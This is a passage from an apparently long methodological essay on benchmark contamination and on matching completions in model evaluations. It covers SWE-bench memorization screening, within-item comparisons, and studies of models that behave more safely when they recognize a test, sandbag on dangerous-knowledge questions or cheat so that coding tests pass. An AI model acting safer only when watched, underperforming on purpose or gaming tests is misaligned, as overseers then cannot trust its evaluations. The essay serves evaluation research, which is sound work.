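or 5.2 points. The gap, original minus remix, is −1.9 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −12.0 to 8.2. The upper end is as large as the worst gap on GSM1k.

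A paired analysis can be more precise, because each variant has its own original. Its standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{d-g^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $d$ is the share of pairs in which the model gets one version right and the other wrong, and $g$ is the gap. When the gap is small, $g^2$ hardly matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual significance level, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors.

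| Pairs with different results | Standard error (points) | Gap that 100 pairs would detect 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 27% (results unrelated) | 5.2 | 14.5 |

Anthropic does not report how many pairs had different results. If 20% did, evaluators would need about 630 pairs to detect a 5-point gap and about 3,900 to detect a 2-point gap. Repeated runs on the same 100 items would reduce the random variation between attempts, but not the uncertainty from having so few items.

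All three models did better on the remix, but this does not rule out memorization. They answered the same 100 items, so their results are not independent, and a slightly easier remix would produce the same pattern. If the variants were 5 points easier and memorization added 3 points to the scores on the originals, the remix score would be 2 points higher, about what the chart shows for Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes the variants as roughly equal in difficulty and ambiguity but reports no separate measurement of either.

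### Why Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro

Anthropic left MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, out of the card, though it would normally have reported a score. It had found a large share of the images in its training data, mostly from textbooks, homework-help sites and collections of documents. Only a few of the questions, such as those about charts and figures, were easy to rewrite at the same difficulty, and Anthropic judged that testing only those would give a biased picture of the whole benchmark.

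This was a reasonable decision, but it left readers without a score to compare with those of other models. For the SWE-bench coding benchmarks in the same card, Anthropic flagged the problems that a model might have memorized and recalculated the scores without them, which requires no new items.

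## Flagged and unflagged items within one benchmark

Evaluators who can't write new items often flag the items that a model may have memorized, remove them, and recalculate the scores instead. If the model still leads an earlier model on the remaining items, they conclude that memorization does not explain its lead.

Removing flagged items does not control for difficulty as matching does, because the removed items may be harder or easier than the rest. In the first version of the 500-item example, removing the 60 flagged items lowers the model's score from 50.6% to 47.5%, even though the model had memorized nothing.

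One model's lead over another can also change because the flagged items differ in difficulty from the rest. Suppose a new model solves 95% of 400 easier items and 70% of 100 harder ones, while an old model solves 90% and 30%. The new model leads by 12 percentage points overall. If the evaluators flag 40 harder items and 10 easier ones, its lead on the other 450 is 9.7 points, and it would look as if memorization had produced part of the overall lead. If they flag 50 easier items instead, the lead grows to 12.8 points, which could hide a real effect of memorization.

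### How Anthropic screened SWE-bench for memorized solutions

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic used this check on the SWE-bench coding benchmarks. Each problem comes from an issue that developers of a public software project have already fixed. The model gets the description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and it writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). It solves the problem if the patched code passes tests that the model has not seen. The developers' own fix, called the gold patch, is public, so it may be in the training data.

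A Claude model acting as an auditor compared each patch with the gold patch and gave it a memorization probability between 0 and 1. It looked for signs such as code copied word for word where other solutions were possible, or comments with the same distinctive wording. It was told to discount any similarity that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A separate rule flagged patches that shared a lot of comment text with the gold patch. In one case, the model writing the patch worked out, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch and reproduced its exact helper functions.

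The card clearly states that Anthropic ran both detectors on every attempt by every model and removed a problem from every model's score if any attempt was flagged. Outside accounts disagree about whether problems flagged for one model were removed for all. The card calls the removal rule conservative against Mythos Preview because it also removes problems that the older models may have memorized. But removing a problem that only an older model had memorized would help Mythos Preview in the comparison, since it removes a success from the older model's results.

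Anthropic recalculated the scores across the whole range of thresholds instead of choosing one cutoff. A threshold of 1.0 keeps every problem, while 0.7 removes 8–15% of each benchmark and narrows Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The last column below subtracts the full 3.5 points from each lead.

| Benchmark | Problems in the analysis | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead (points) | Smallest possible lead at 0.7 |
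|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 297 | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |

Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every threshold, although the results became unstable once fewer than about 30 problems were left. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement, and added that the model made similar gains on internal benchmarks that are not in any training data. The card's discussion of contamination gives no scores for those benchmarks, so readers can't check how similar the gains were.

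The persistent lead is fairly good evidence that memorization does not explain it, especially on SWE-bench Pro. For memorization to explain the remaining 9.6-point lead on SWE-bench Verified, the detectors must have missed more than 40 memorized solutions to problems that Mythos Preview could not otherwise solve, although they removed only 40 to 75 problems. On SWE-bench Pro, they must have missed at least 130, compared with 58 to 110 removed.

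The sweep also suggests that the flagged problems were harder than the rest. As the filter loosened and flagged problems returned, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The card says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder flagged problems. The same pattern would also be expected from a more capable model, which loses less accuracy as problems get harder. Comparing flagged problems with equally hard unflagged ones could separate these explanations, whereas removing problems can't.

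### A simulated model whose whole lead comes from cheating

*anthropic-error*, by kmdupr33 of the Philosophical Hacker blog, uses a simulation to challenge Anthropic's conclusion. In the simulation, a model's whole lead comes from cheating, but the model keeps most of that lead after filtering.

An older model attempts 500 problems and has an 80% chance of solving each one. Every attempt gets a random memorization probability between 0.05 and 0.9, whether or not it succeeds. The new model has the same results, except that it cheats on about half of the problems the older model failed, which raises its pass rate to about 90%. The detector raises the memorization probabilities of the cheated solutions by a random amount between 0.1 and 0.65, but never above 0.9.

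The code then filters each model's problems by that model's own memorization probabilities, so the two models are scored on different problems. The table shows the resulting average lead, calculated from the distributions in the code, alongside the lead under the card's rule, which removes a flagged problem for both models.

| Threshold | Lead with separate filters (points) | Lead with the card's rule (points) |
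|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (all problems kept) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

With separate filters, the new model would keep a lead even if the detector caught every cheated solution and nothing else. It would score 400 out of 450, or 88.9%. The older model's score would still include its 50 failures on the problems removed for the new model, so it would stay at 400 out of 500, or 80%. Under the card's rule, the two models would tie at 400 out of 450.

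The simulation's main result therefore depends on an assumption that does not match the card. The simulation also gives failed patches the same memorization probabilities as honest successes, although a failed patch is less likely to resemble the gold patch. At a threshold of 0.7, the card's rule would remove 28% of the simulated problems, about twice the largest share that Anthropic removed.

The simulation's other assumptions are closer to what the card reports. The number of problems and the older model's pass rate are about right for SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic acknowledges that its detectors are imperfect. The simulated model also cheats on problems that the older model failed, where Anthropic suspects some memorization.

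A version of the objection still applies under the card's rule. If the detector gave cheated solutions the same range of probabilities as honest ones, the filter would remove the same share of each, and the lead would stay near 10 points at every threshold. This could happen if a model had memorized how the developers fixed a problem but wrote the code differently. Trying every threshold does not help, because they all use the same probabilities.

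### Flags that fall mostly on successes

A model's patch that resembles the gold patch will usually pass the tests. Detectors that compare the model's patch with the gold patch will therefore flag mostly successes, even when the model has memorized nothing.

Suppose a model honestly solves 400 of 500 problems. By coincidence, a detector flags 10% of the successful patches and none of the failed ones. The model's pass rate is 100% on the 40 flagged problems and 78.3% on the other 460, a gap of 21.7 points.

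Matching on difficulty would not remove this bias, and the gap in pass rates would be larger on hard problems. In a bin of 100 hard problems with a pass rate of 20%, the detector would flag 2 of the 20 successes. The pass rates would be 100% for the flagged problems and 18.4% for the rest.

These coincidental flags can also widen a stronger model's lead. Suppose a new model honestly solves the same 400 problems and 50 more, and each successful patch from either model has an independent 10% chance of being flagged. Under the card's rule, a flag on either model's patch removes the problem. The filter removes about 76 of the 400 shared successes but only 5 of the new model's 50 extra ones, so the lead grows slightly, from 10 points to 10.7.

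To avoid this bias, evaluators need flags that do not depend on the model's attempts at the problems.

### BenchChecker and the time a person would need

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) flags a problem as contaminated if the model was trained on the repository (the project's collection of code) and the fix was still there at the model's training cutoff. To test whether the model was trained on the repository, the method gives it fragments that recur in the code and checks whether it completes them with a rare word that the context does not suggest.

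In tests on three open models with known training data, BenchChecker flagged at most about 10% of the clean problems, and on SWE-bench Verified it flagged about 98% of the contaminated ones. For the ten leading systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of October 2025, it flagged 326 of the 500 problems (65%) for eight systems and 351 (70%) for the two based on GPT-5. These shares are far higher than Anthropic's 8–15% because BenchChecker flags problems whose fixes were probably in a model's training data, including those the model has not memorized.

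SWE-bench Verified groups its problems by human estimates of how long a person would need to fix them. On problems of one to four hours, removing the contaminated ones cut every system's pass rate by at least 20% in relative terms. Wu and colleagues report drops below 10% for shorter problems, but their results include three drops of 10.7–13.6% on problems of under 15 minutes. On problems of 15 to 60 minutes, no system lost more than 3.4%, and two improved slightly.

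The published drops compare the remaining problems with the full benchmark, which includes them. Subtracting the counts for the remaining problems from those for the full benchmark allows a direct comparison of flagged and unflagged problems. These are the results for the top system, which used the model Doubao-Seed.

| Estimated fixing time | All problems | Flagged, solved | Unflagged, solved | Gap (points) |
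|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 121 of 137 (88.3%) | 48 of 57 (84.2%) | 4.1 |
| 15–60 minutes | 261 | 132 of 170 (77.6%) | 73 of 91 (80.2%) | −2.6 |
| 1–4 hours | 42 | 10 of 17 (58.8%) | 9 of 25 (36.0%) | 22.8 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 50.0 |
| All | 500 | 264 of 326 (81.0%) | 130 of 174 (74.7%) | 6.3 |

The problems left after filtering are harder on average. Problems that take one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of the remaining problems, so overall scores would fall somewhat even without memorization. Weighting the gap in each difficulty class by its number of flagged problems gives a matched gap of 1.9 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −5.4 to 9.1.

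The same calculation for all ten systems gives raw gaps of 6.3 to 12.8 points, averaging 9.7, and matched gaps of 1.9 to 8.1 points, averaging 4.9. Matching the problems on fixing time therefore removes about half of the raw gap. All ten matched gaps are positive, but none is clearly different from zero, and the largest has an interval from −0.2 to 16.4. The ten results are also far from independent, since the systems attempted the same problems and seven of them used Claude 4 models.

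Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorization as problems get harder. The 22.8-point gap on problems of one to four hours fits that conclusion, but its interval runs from about −7 to 53 points. If the top system had solved one more of the 25 unflagged problems in that class, its relative drop would have been 16.0% instead of 20.4%.

They also report that contamination matters less for newer models. The overall drop was 42.5% for the best system using GPT-4 (2023) and 10.3% for the best using GPT-5 (2025). But the same loss in percentage points is a smaller relative drop for a model with a higher score. The raw gap between flagged and unflagged problems shrank much less, from 12.9 points for GPT-4 to 10.5 for GPT-5.

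Fixing time is a coarse measure of difficulty, since a problem that takes 15 minutes may be much easier than one that takes 55. The flagged and unflagged problems may also differ in other ways. A fix goes unflagged if developers have since removed or rewritten it, and code that changes often may be harder to work on. Some unflagged fixes may also be in the training data through older copies of the repository, which would make the measured gap between the two groups too small.

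### OpenAI's audit and the standing of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keep 500. It withdrew its support for the benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them (about 82) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In one, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned.

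A model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage on such problems, because the fix may reveal what the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, GPT-5.2 wrote that a parameter had probably been added around version 4.1 of the software, a detail that was not in the problem description.

The audit is a reason to doubt Anthropic's conclusion about this benchmark. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 of the 500 problems on average, so it must have solved at least 51 of the 82 flawed ones. Opus 4.6 failed about 96, which could include all 82. Much of Mythos Preview's 65-problem lead could therefore come from problems where remembering the fix helps. OpenAI may have judged some of these problems too harshly, and a capable model might guess a conventional function name. But a model could also recall the name and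 write the rest of the patch itself, which an auditor comparing patches could easily miss.

OpenAI also tested directly for memorization by using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns. It used another model to rate how much specific detail they produced. All three reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the problem description for some problems. This method flags a problem without using the model's attempts to solve it, so it avoids the bias toward successes. OpenAI says it found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, but it gives no pass rates and does not mention matching on difficulty.

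OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found contamination to be rarer and less severe. Anthropic continued to report scores on both. A table in R&D World (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified scores of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, taken from their June 2026 system card, but none for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Anthropic also published less about memorization for some later models. In a footnote to its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said the model's improvement over Opus 4.6 held after excluding problems with signs of memorization. The blogger ddxgz, in *incomparable swe bench pro scores*, complained that Anthropic did not identify those problems or give the score without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified and refers readers to the Mythos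 Preview card for its memorization screening, an earlier analysis that could not have included Opus 4.8's patches.

### A matched control for SWE-bench

To measure how much memorization contributes to a new model's lead, evaluators would need flags that don't depend on whether the model solved the problem, such as flags from code history or direct questioning. The control group could be problems from the same repositories, with fixes written after every tested model's training cutoff. Evaluators would also need to check the tests in both groups, because a problem with faulty tests may be nearly impossible without memorization but easy with it.

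The difficulty scores would probably have to come from people. Reference models that had never seen the fixes would be better in principle, but they are hard to find for these problems. Wu and colleagues flagged 368 of the 500 problems even for GPT-4, and the best system using it solved only 112. Engineers could estimate how long each problem would take to fix, or solve a sample under timed conditions, without knowing which group each problem was in.

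Evaluators would then compare the new model's lead on flagged problems with its lead on equally difficult controls:

$$\text{excess lead} = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\left[(N_j^{\text{flagged}}-O_j^{\text{flagged}})-(N_j^{\text{control}}-O_j^{\text{control}})\right]$$

Here $N_j$ and $O_j$ are the new and old models' pass rates in difficulty bin $j$, and $n_j/n$ is the bin's share of the flagged problems, as in the matched gap. If the new model leads by 30 points on hard flagged problems and by 28 on hard controls, memorization accounts for about 2 points of its lead in that bin. If it leads by only 5 points on the controls, memorization probably accounts for most of the 30-point lead.

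If both models gained equally from memorization, the excess lead would still be zero, so evaluators should also report each model's own matched gap. They would also need more hard problems than SWE-bench Verified contains, since only 45 of its 500 problems are estimated to take over an hour to fix.

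## Matching completions, and what must not be matched on

Some features of an item apply to every attempt a model makes at it, such as whether the item leaked into the model's training data. Other features vary between completions. For example, a model may remark that a task looks like a test in only three of its ten attempts. Evaluators then want to know whether completions with the remark pass more or less often than other completions of equal difficulty.

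Evaluators can match completions using difficulty bins, as they do for items, by giving each completion the difficulty score of its item. A stricter method compares only completions of the same item. This keeps the item's topic, wording and difficulty the same, and it needs no difficulty score, so errors in the score can't affect the match.

### Comparing completions of the same item

In a hypothetical safety test, a model receives four harmful requests ten times each. The evaluators count how often it refuses, with and without a remark that it is being tested.

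| Request | Refused, with the remark | Refused, without it | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | – | – |
| B | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 |
| C | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 25 |
| D | – | 0 of 10 | – |
| All | 15 of 17 (88.2%) | 6 of 23 (26.1%) | 62.1 |

The raw gap of 62.1 points comes mostly from requests A and D. On A, the model always makes the remark and always refuses, and on D it never does either. The within-item gap leaves out both requests. It is a matched gap in which each item is its own bin, weighted by the number of completions with the remark. Here it is $\tfrac{5}{7}(0)+\tfrac{2}{7}(25)=7.1$ points.

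Requests A and D drop out because the model made the remark in every attempt at A and in none at D, which leaves nothing to compare within either request. The result rests on 7 of the 17 completions with the remark, and it describes only requests on which the model sometimes makes it. Those are probably the less obvious tests, and the remark may have a larger or smaller effect on the others. Grouping requests into difficulty bins could keep request A if the model made no remark on another request that was equally easy to refuse, but the two requests might differ in other ways.

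A within-prompt comparison can lose many items when the feature is uncommon. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, sampled three completions for each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. Of the six models, Olmo3-32B showed signs of recognizing the test most often, in 183 of its 3,000 completions (6.1%). At least 817 of the prompts therefore had no such completion and would drop out of the comparison. Only four of the 183 completions showed more than a weak or ambiguous sign.

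An item on which the outcome never changes still counts in the average gap, but it contributes nothing to a Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio. For example, if the model refuses a request in all ten attempts and makes the remark in only some of them, the request enters the average with a gap of zero.

### How much the problem alone predicts

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) applied within-item comparison to claims about reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. Several research groups had trained probes to predict from a model's activations, sometimes after only a few tokens, whether an attempt would succeed. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen successful attempt higher than a randomly chosen failed one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

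The two attempts in such a pair may come from the same problem or from different ones, so the overall figure is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. If the model attempts each problem only once, $\lambda$ is zero. A probe can then do well by recognizing easy problems, without detecting anything about how the attempt is going.

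Difficulty alone can produce a score within the range of published scores. Bulut predicted the outcome of each of 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 completions from the results of the other attempts at the same problem. The predictor had no access to the reasoning or the problem, but its AUROC was 0.873, and published scores range from 0.79 to 0.95.

Bulut then reconstructed one of the published probes using 128 maths problems, each with 256 attempts by a small reasoning model. After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems and 0.496 within them (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). Only 22 of the 128 problems had enough variation in outcome for the within-problem test, although they accounted for 94% of the failures. A follow-up analysis found some information about the individual attempt, but the amount was small on average and mostly came from three problems.

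Bulut concludes that anyone reporting such a score should include either a within-problem evaluation or a question-only baseline, which predicts the outcome from information available before the attempt begins. His own baseline used the problem's text, topic and difficulty level, along with the identity of the model attempting it, and reached an AUROC of 0.83. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. The interval for the improvement runs from −0.05 to 0.17, so a moderate effect remains possible. Evaluators could apply the same requirement to safety, where a remark that predicts refusal is of little interest if the request predicts it just as well.

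The predictor based on other attempts also distorts matching, because it gives successes and failures on the same item different scores. Suppose a model solves an item in five of ten attempts. For each successful attempt, four of the other nine succeeded (44%), and for each failed attempt, five did (56%). If evaluators used these figures as difficulty scores and put a bin edge at 50%, all the failures would fall in the easier bin and all the successes in the harder one. Every attempt at an item should therefore have the same difficulty score, taken from reference models or from a separate batch of attempts.

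### Reasoning compared with a fresh start

Bulut also examined supposed breakthroughs, points in a trace after which the model suddenly seems able to reach the answer. Researchers usually look for them by cutting off the trace and letting the model continue several times with a fixed number of tokens. If most continuations succeed, they credit the reasoning before the cut. But the remaining work may simply have become short enough to fit within the token limit, and a fresh attempt with the same total number of tokens might have succeeded too.

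To test this, Bulut ran fresh attempts at 89 maths problems with two small models, for a total of 178 problem-model cells. Reasoning before the cut counted as essential if at least three-quarters of the continuations succeeded, their success rate was at least 50 percentage points above that of fresh attempts with equal total tokens, and fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens usually failed. Only one cell passed this restart control.

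The earlier reasoning still had some value. In all nine cases where Bulut could match the totals exactly for long traces, continuing did better than starting again, but fresh attempts with more tokens usually solved those problems too, so the reasoning mostly saved tokens. Larger models may behave differently. Bulut also selected problems of intermediate difficulty, so one in 178 is not an estimate of how common breakthroughs are overall.

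### Length and success in people and models

Controlling for the item can also reveal a relationship that does not appear in the totals. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared how long people and reasoning models worked on successful and failed attempts, using seconds for people and tokens for models.

On a set of 400 visual puzzles, successful human attempts took about 8% longer than failed ones overall, but about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle. The overall figure is smaller because people solve easy puzzles faster and more often, which offsets most of the extra time that successful attempts take on a given puzzle.

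The models' failed attempts had longer traces than their successful ones, and this remained true when Wang analysed people and models together and held the puzzle fixed. On a relational-reasoning test, failed traces were also longer overall. When Wang held the item fixed, successful traces were longer in the models' results alone, but failed traces were longer once he included the human results. Each model made only five to eight errors on that test, so these estimates are fragile.

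The human and model data also contain a confound that remains when the item is held fixed. Each model attempted each item only once, so the comparison is between different models, and a model that is bad at a particular puzzle may also write more about it. To learn whether one model's longer attempts fail more often, researchers would need several attempts by that model at each item.

### Why not to match on length or correctness

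Comparing completions of the same item is safe because the item exists before the completion begins. A completion's length and correctness are determined later, so the feature under study may have affected them. If it has, matching on them can remove a real difference or create a false one.

Suppose a model acts unsafely in 5% of its long completions and 20% of its short ones. Remarking on a possible test leads the model to reason for longer, so 80% of the completions with the remark are long, compared with 20% of those without it. The remark then lowers the unsafe rate by 9 points, from 17% to 8%. Evaluators who matched on length would find no difference, because the remark lowers the rate only by making completions longer.

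Matching on correctness can produce a difference where none exists. Suppose a coding model cheats in 10% of its completions of a task, with or without the remark, and cheating always passes the tests. The model also solves the task honestly in 60% of completions with the remark and 30% without it. Evaluators who looked only at passing completions would find cheating in 10 of every 70 with the remark (14%) and 10 of every 40 without it (25%). The remark would seem to reduce cheating, although it only makes honest success more common.

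Restricting the comparison to correct completions does not make the two groups equally difficult. A model that passes 90% of easy items and 20% of hard ones produces correct completions on both, so one group may still contain more completions from hard items.

Equalizing length is reasonable when the researchers set the length themselves, as Bulut did by giving continued and fresh attempts the same number of tokens. It can also be reasonable when the measurement depends on length by construction. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) traced the path of a model's activations as it wrote. They defined directness as the straight-line distance between the start and end of the path, divided by the path's length. Longer completions have less direct paths almost automatically, and harder problems lead to longer completions.

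Before correction for length, directness fell as problems got harder. After the researchers subtracted the directness expected from length alone, it rose with difficulty in programming, mathematics and logic problems. The correlation was strongest in programming, with a median of 0.41 for reasoning models and −0.04 for comparable models without reasoning training. Either result alone could mislead a reader. The raw result describes everything that changes when a problem gets harder, including length, while the corrected result describes whether the path is straighter than usual for its length.

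After failing at a task several times, a model might remark that the task must be a test. The failures would then have led to the remark, but comparing completions of the same item could still make the remark look like the cause. Evaluators can reduce this problem by counting only remarks that come before the model's first attempt at a solution.

### Remarks about being tested

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. Researchers use the term *verbalized evaluation awareness* for remarks in a model's reasoning that it is being tested. According to Heidari and colleagues, such remarks were so common in one leading model that an outside evaluator considered its own tests unreliable and declined to give an assessment.

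Judging by secondhand accounts, two 2026 papers seem to disagree about how much the remarks matter. The first, Aranguri and Bloom's *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, studied open-weight models. The post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* summarizes the paper's conclusion as its title does, and adds that the remarks became about twice as common between two versions of OLMo that differ only by three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes the finding more cautiously, as a frequent correlation between the remarks and safer behaviour. It also reports that in the second paper, Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed the remarks in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers.

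Both findings can be right. A blatantly harmful request may make a model both suspect a test and refuse, even if the suspicion doesn't affect the refusal. For refusals, the equivalent of difficulty is how readily models refuse the request, which evaluators could score by how often reference models refuse it. None of these studies appears to have compared completions with and without the remark at equal difficulty, so it isn't clear how much of the correlation comes from the requests themselves.

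A remark and a refusal may also share a cause inside the model. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found neurons that were unusually active or inactive while a model wrote such remarks. Fixing 5,000 of these neurons at their average values from the rest of the reasoning reduced the share of completions with remarks from 12.6–51.8%, depending on the model and test, to at most 1.4%. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect on the remarks.

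In one model, QwQ-32B, fixing the neurons also reduced refusals, even in completions without a remark. Feng and colleagues estimate that the text of the remark accounts for only 4–10% of that reduction. When they left the neurons' direct contribution to refusal in place, about half of the lost refusals returned while the remarks stayed rare. An experiment that suppresses awareness by changing a model's internals may therefore also change refusal directly. This complicates a Claude Sonnet 4.5 result discussed in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model made fewer remarks about being tested and misbehaved more.

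Experiments that edit the text have the advantage of not altering the model's internals. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks that the user is testing the model's abilities from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. On a set of safety prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after a remark about abilities than after one about boundaries. That difference alone could arise because the two kinds of remark follow different kinds of requests. But when the researchers inserted such remarks into completions that had none, 10 of 11 wordings shifted compliance in the expected direction. If evaluators treat all of these remarks as one feature, the two effects can partly cancel, which may explain a small average effect.

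Researchers can also tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' values bias their answers, found somewhat less bias in completions that mentioned testing. Adding a note to every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias. The second result is better evidence of an effect because the underlying prompts were the same. However, it shows the effect of telling a model about a test, and a model's own suspicion may have a weaker effect.

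Some studies remove the completions with a remark. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) did so to check whether awareness explained the difference between cues delivered in the user's message and cues delivered through a tool. In the three models whose gaps widened most, the gaps grew slightly after the removal, for instance from 0.215 to 0.241 for Kimi K2.6, so the flagged completions did not explain the difference. The paper acknowledges that selection effects remain possible. Removing completions changes the mix of items, just as removing flagged problems from a benchmark does.

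### Awareness without a remark

A completion without the remark may still come from a model that has recognized the test. Donnelly and colleagues cite findings by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the test situations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The rate of spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

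Silent awareness makes the gap between matched groups too small. Suppose awareness raises the model's refusal rate from 50% to 70%, and the model is silently aware in 40% of the completions without a remark. The refusal rate in the control group will then be 58%, and the evaluators will find a gap of 12 points instead of 20, even if they compare completions of the same request.

No available method reliably finds these silent cases. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognized a test, while rarely mentioning this in its reasoning. Ten probes and two other kinds of method all failed to predict the symbol reliably from the model's activations, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues. The amount of silent awareness also depends on the conditions. In *measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, specially trained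 models nearly always mentioned the test when they behaved as if they were in one, but they left much of their awareness unmentioned when they had to answer without reasoning.

Within-item gaps and insertion experiments would be most useful together. If completions with the remark are much safer than other completions of the same request, but inserting the remark changes little, the remark is probably a sign of something else in the model that affects its behaviour. If the gap and the effect of insertion are about the same size, the remark itself is a more likely cause.

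### The same question in two wordings

A model that sandbags, or deliberately does badly, on a test of dangerous knowledge would look less dangerous than it is. To check for this, evaluators can word each question both as an exam question and as a casual message from a user, then compare the model's accuracy. Both versions test the same fact, so each question has its own matched control, and evaluators can make the comparison even if the model never remarks on the test.

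The casual version should differ from the exam version only in style. Writers can adapt it from the exam text to keep the content the same. Both versions should ask for free-form answers, because a list of options looks like an exam even in a casual message.

The wording may still affect how hard the question is. Suppose a model answers 52% of the exam versions correctly and 70% of the casual ones, while reference models with no sign of sandbagging score 66% and 68%. The ordinary effect of the wording then accounts for about 2 points of the tested model's 18-point gap, leaving 16 unexplained. Sandbagging could explain them, but so could an unusual sensitivity to formal language. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends rewriting test prompts to resemble ordinary use, varying the templates and including null controls. A suitable null control here would be two exam-like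 versions of each question, which should produce about the same accuracy.

A gap near zero doesn't rule out sandbagging. The model may recognize the casual questions as a test too, or underperform whatever the wording.

Refusals need care because the wording of a question can affect whether a model refuses it. Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions and refuses none of the casual versions, so it scores 70% on those. It refuses 40 of the exam versions, including 35 that it could have answered. If the evaluators leave out refusals, its accuracy on the exam versions is 35 out of 60, or 58%. The model would seem to be giving wrong answers on purpose, although it correctly answered every question that it could answer and did not refuse. Comparing only the 60 questions that it answered in both wordings gives 58% for each. The evaluators should then report the 40 refusals separately, since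 a model could also hide its ability by refusing.

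## Sample size and statistical power when the outcome is rare

Matching usually excludes some of the data. This matters little when half of the completions pass, but a safety evaluation may record only a handful of unsafe actions in a thousand completions, and excluding a few of those can make it impossible to tell whether the groups differ. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. A study with low power will usually find no significant difference, whether or not there is one.

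### Where the data go

In a hypothetical safety test, evaluators record 1,500 completions to check whether a model acts unsafely more often when it says the task may be impossible. They sort the completions into five difficulty bins.

| Difficulty bin | Unsafe, with the remark | Unsafe, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 500 |
| 2 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 400 |
| 3 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 2 of 200 (1.0%) |
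| 4 | 3 of 70 (4.3%) | 4 of 100 (4.0%) |
| 5 (hardest) | 5 of 60 (8.3%) | – |
| All | 9 of 300 (3.0%) | 6 of 1,200 (0.5%) |

The overall rate of unsafe actions is six times as high in completions with the remark as in those without it. But the model made the remark in all 60 completions in bin 5, so that bin has no controls and falls outside the overlap. It contains five of the study group's nine unsafe actions.

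Bins 1 and 2 contain 980 completions and no unsafe actions. Each product in the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio includes a count of unsafe actions, so a bin without any adds zero to both the top and the bottom of the fraction and has no effect on the estimate. Only bins 3 and 4 are left:

$$\text{OR}_{\text{MH}} = \frac{\frac{1\times198}{290}+\frac{3\times96}{170}}{\frac{89\times2}{290}+\frac{67\times4}{170}}=\frac{2.38}{2.19}=1.09$$

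Without matching, the odds ratio is 6.2. Matching on difficulty lowers it to 1.09, which suggests that difficulty explains most of the raw difference. But the matched estimate depends on ten unsafe actions, and its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 4.0, so the remark could still be associated with a fourfold increase in the odds or with a large decrease.

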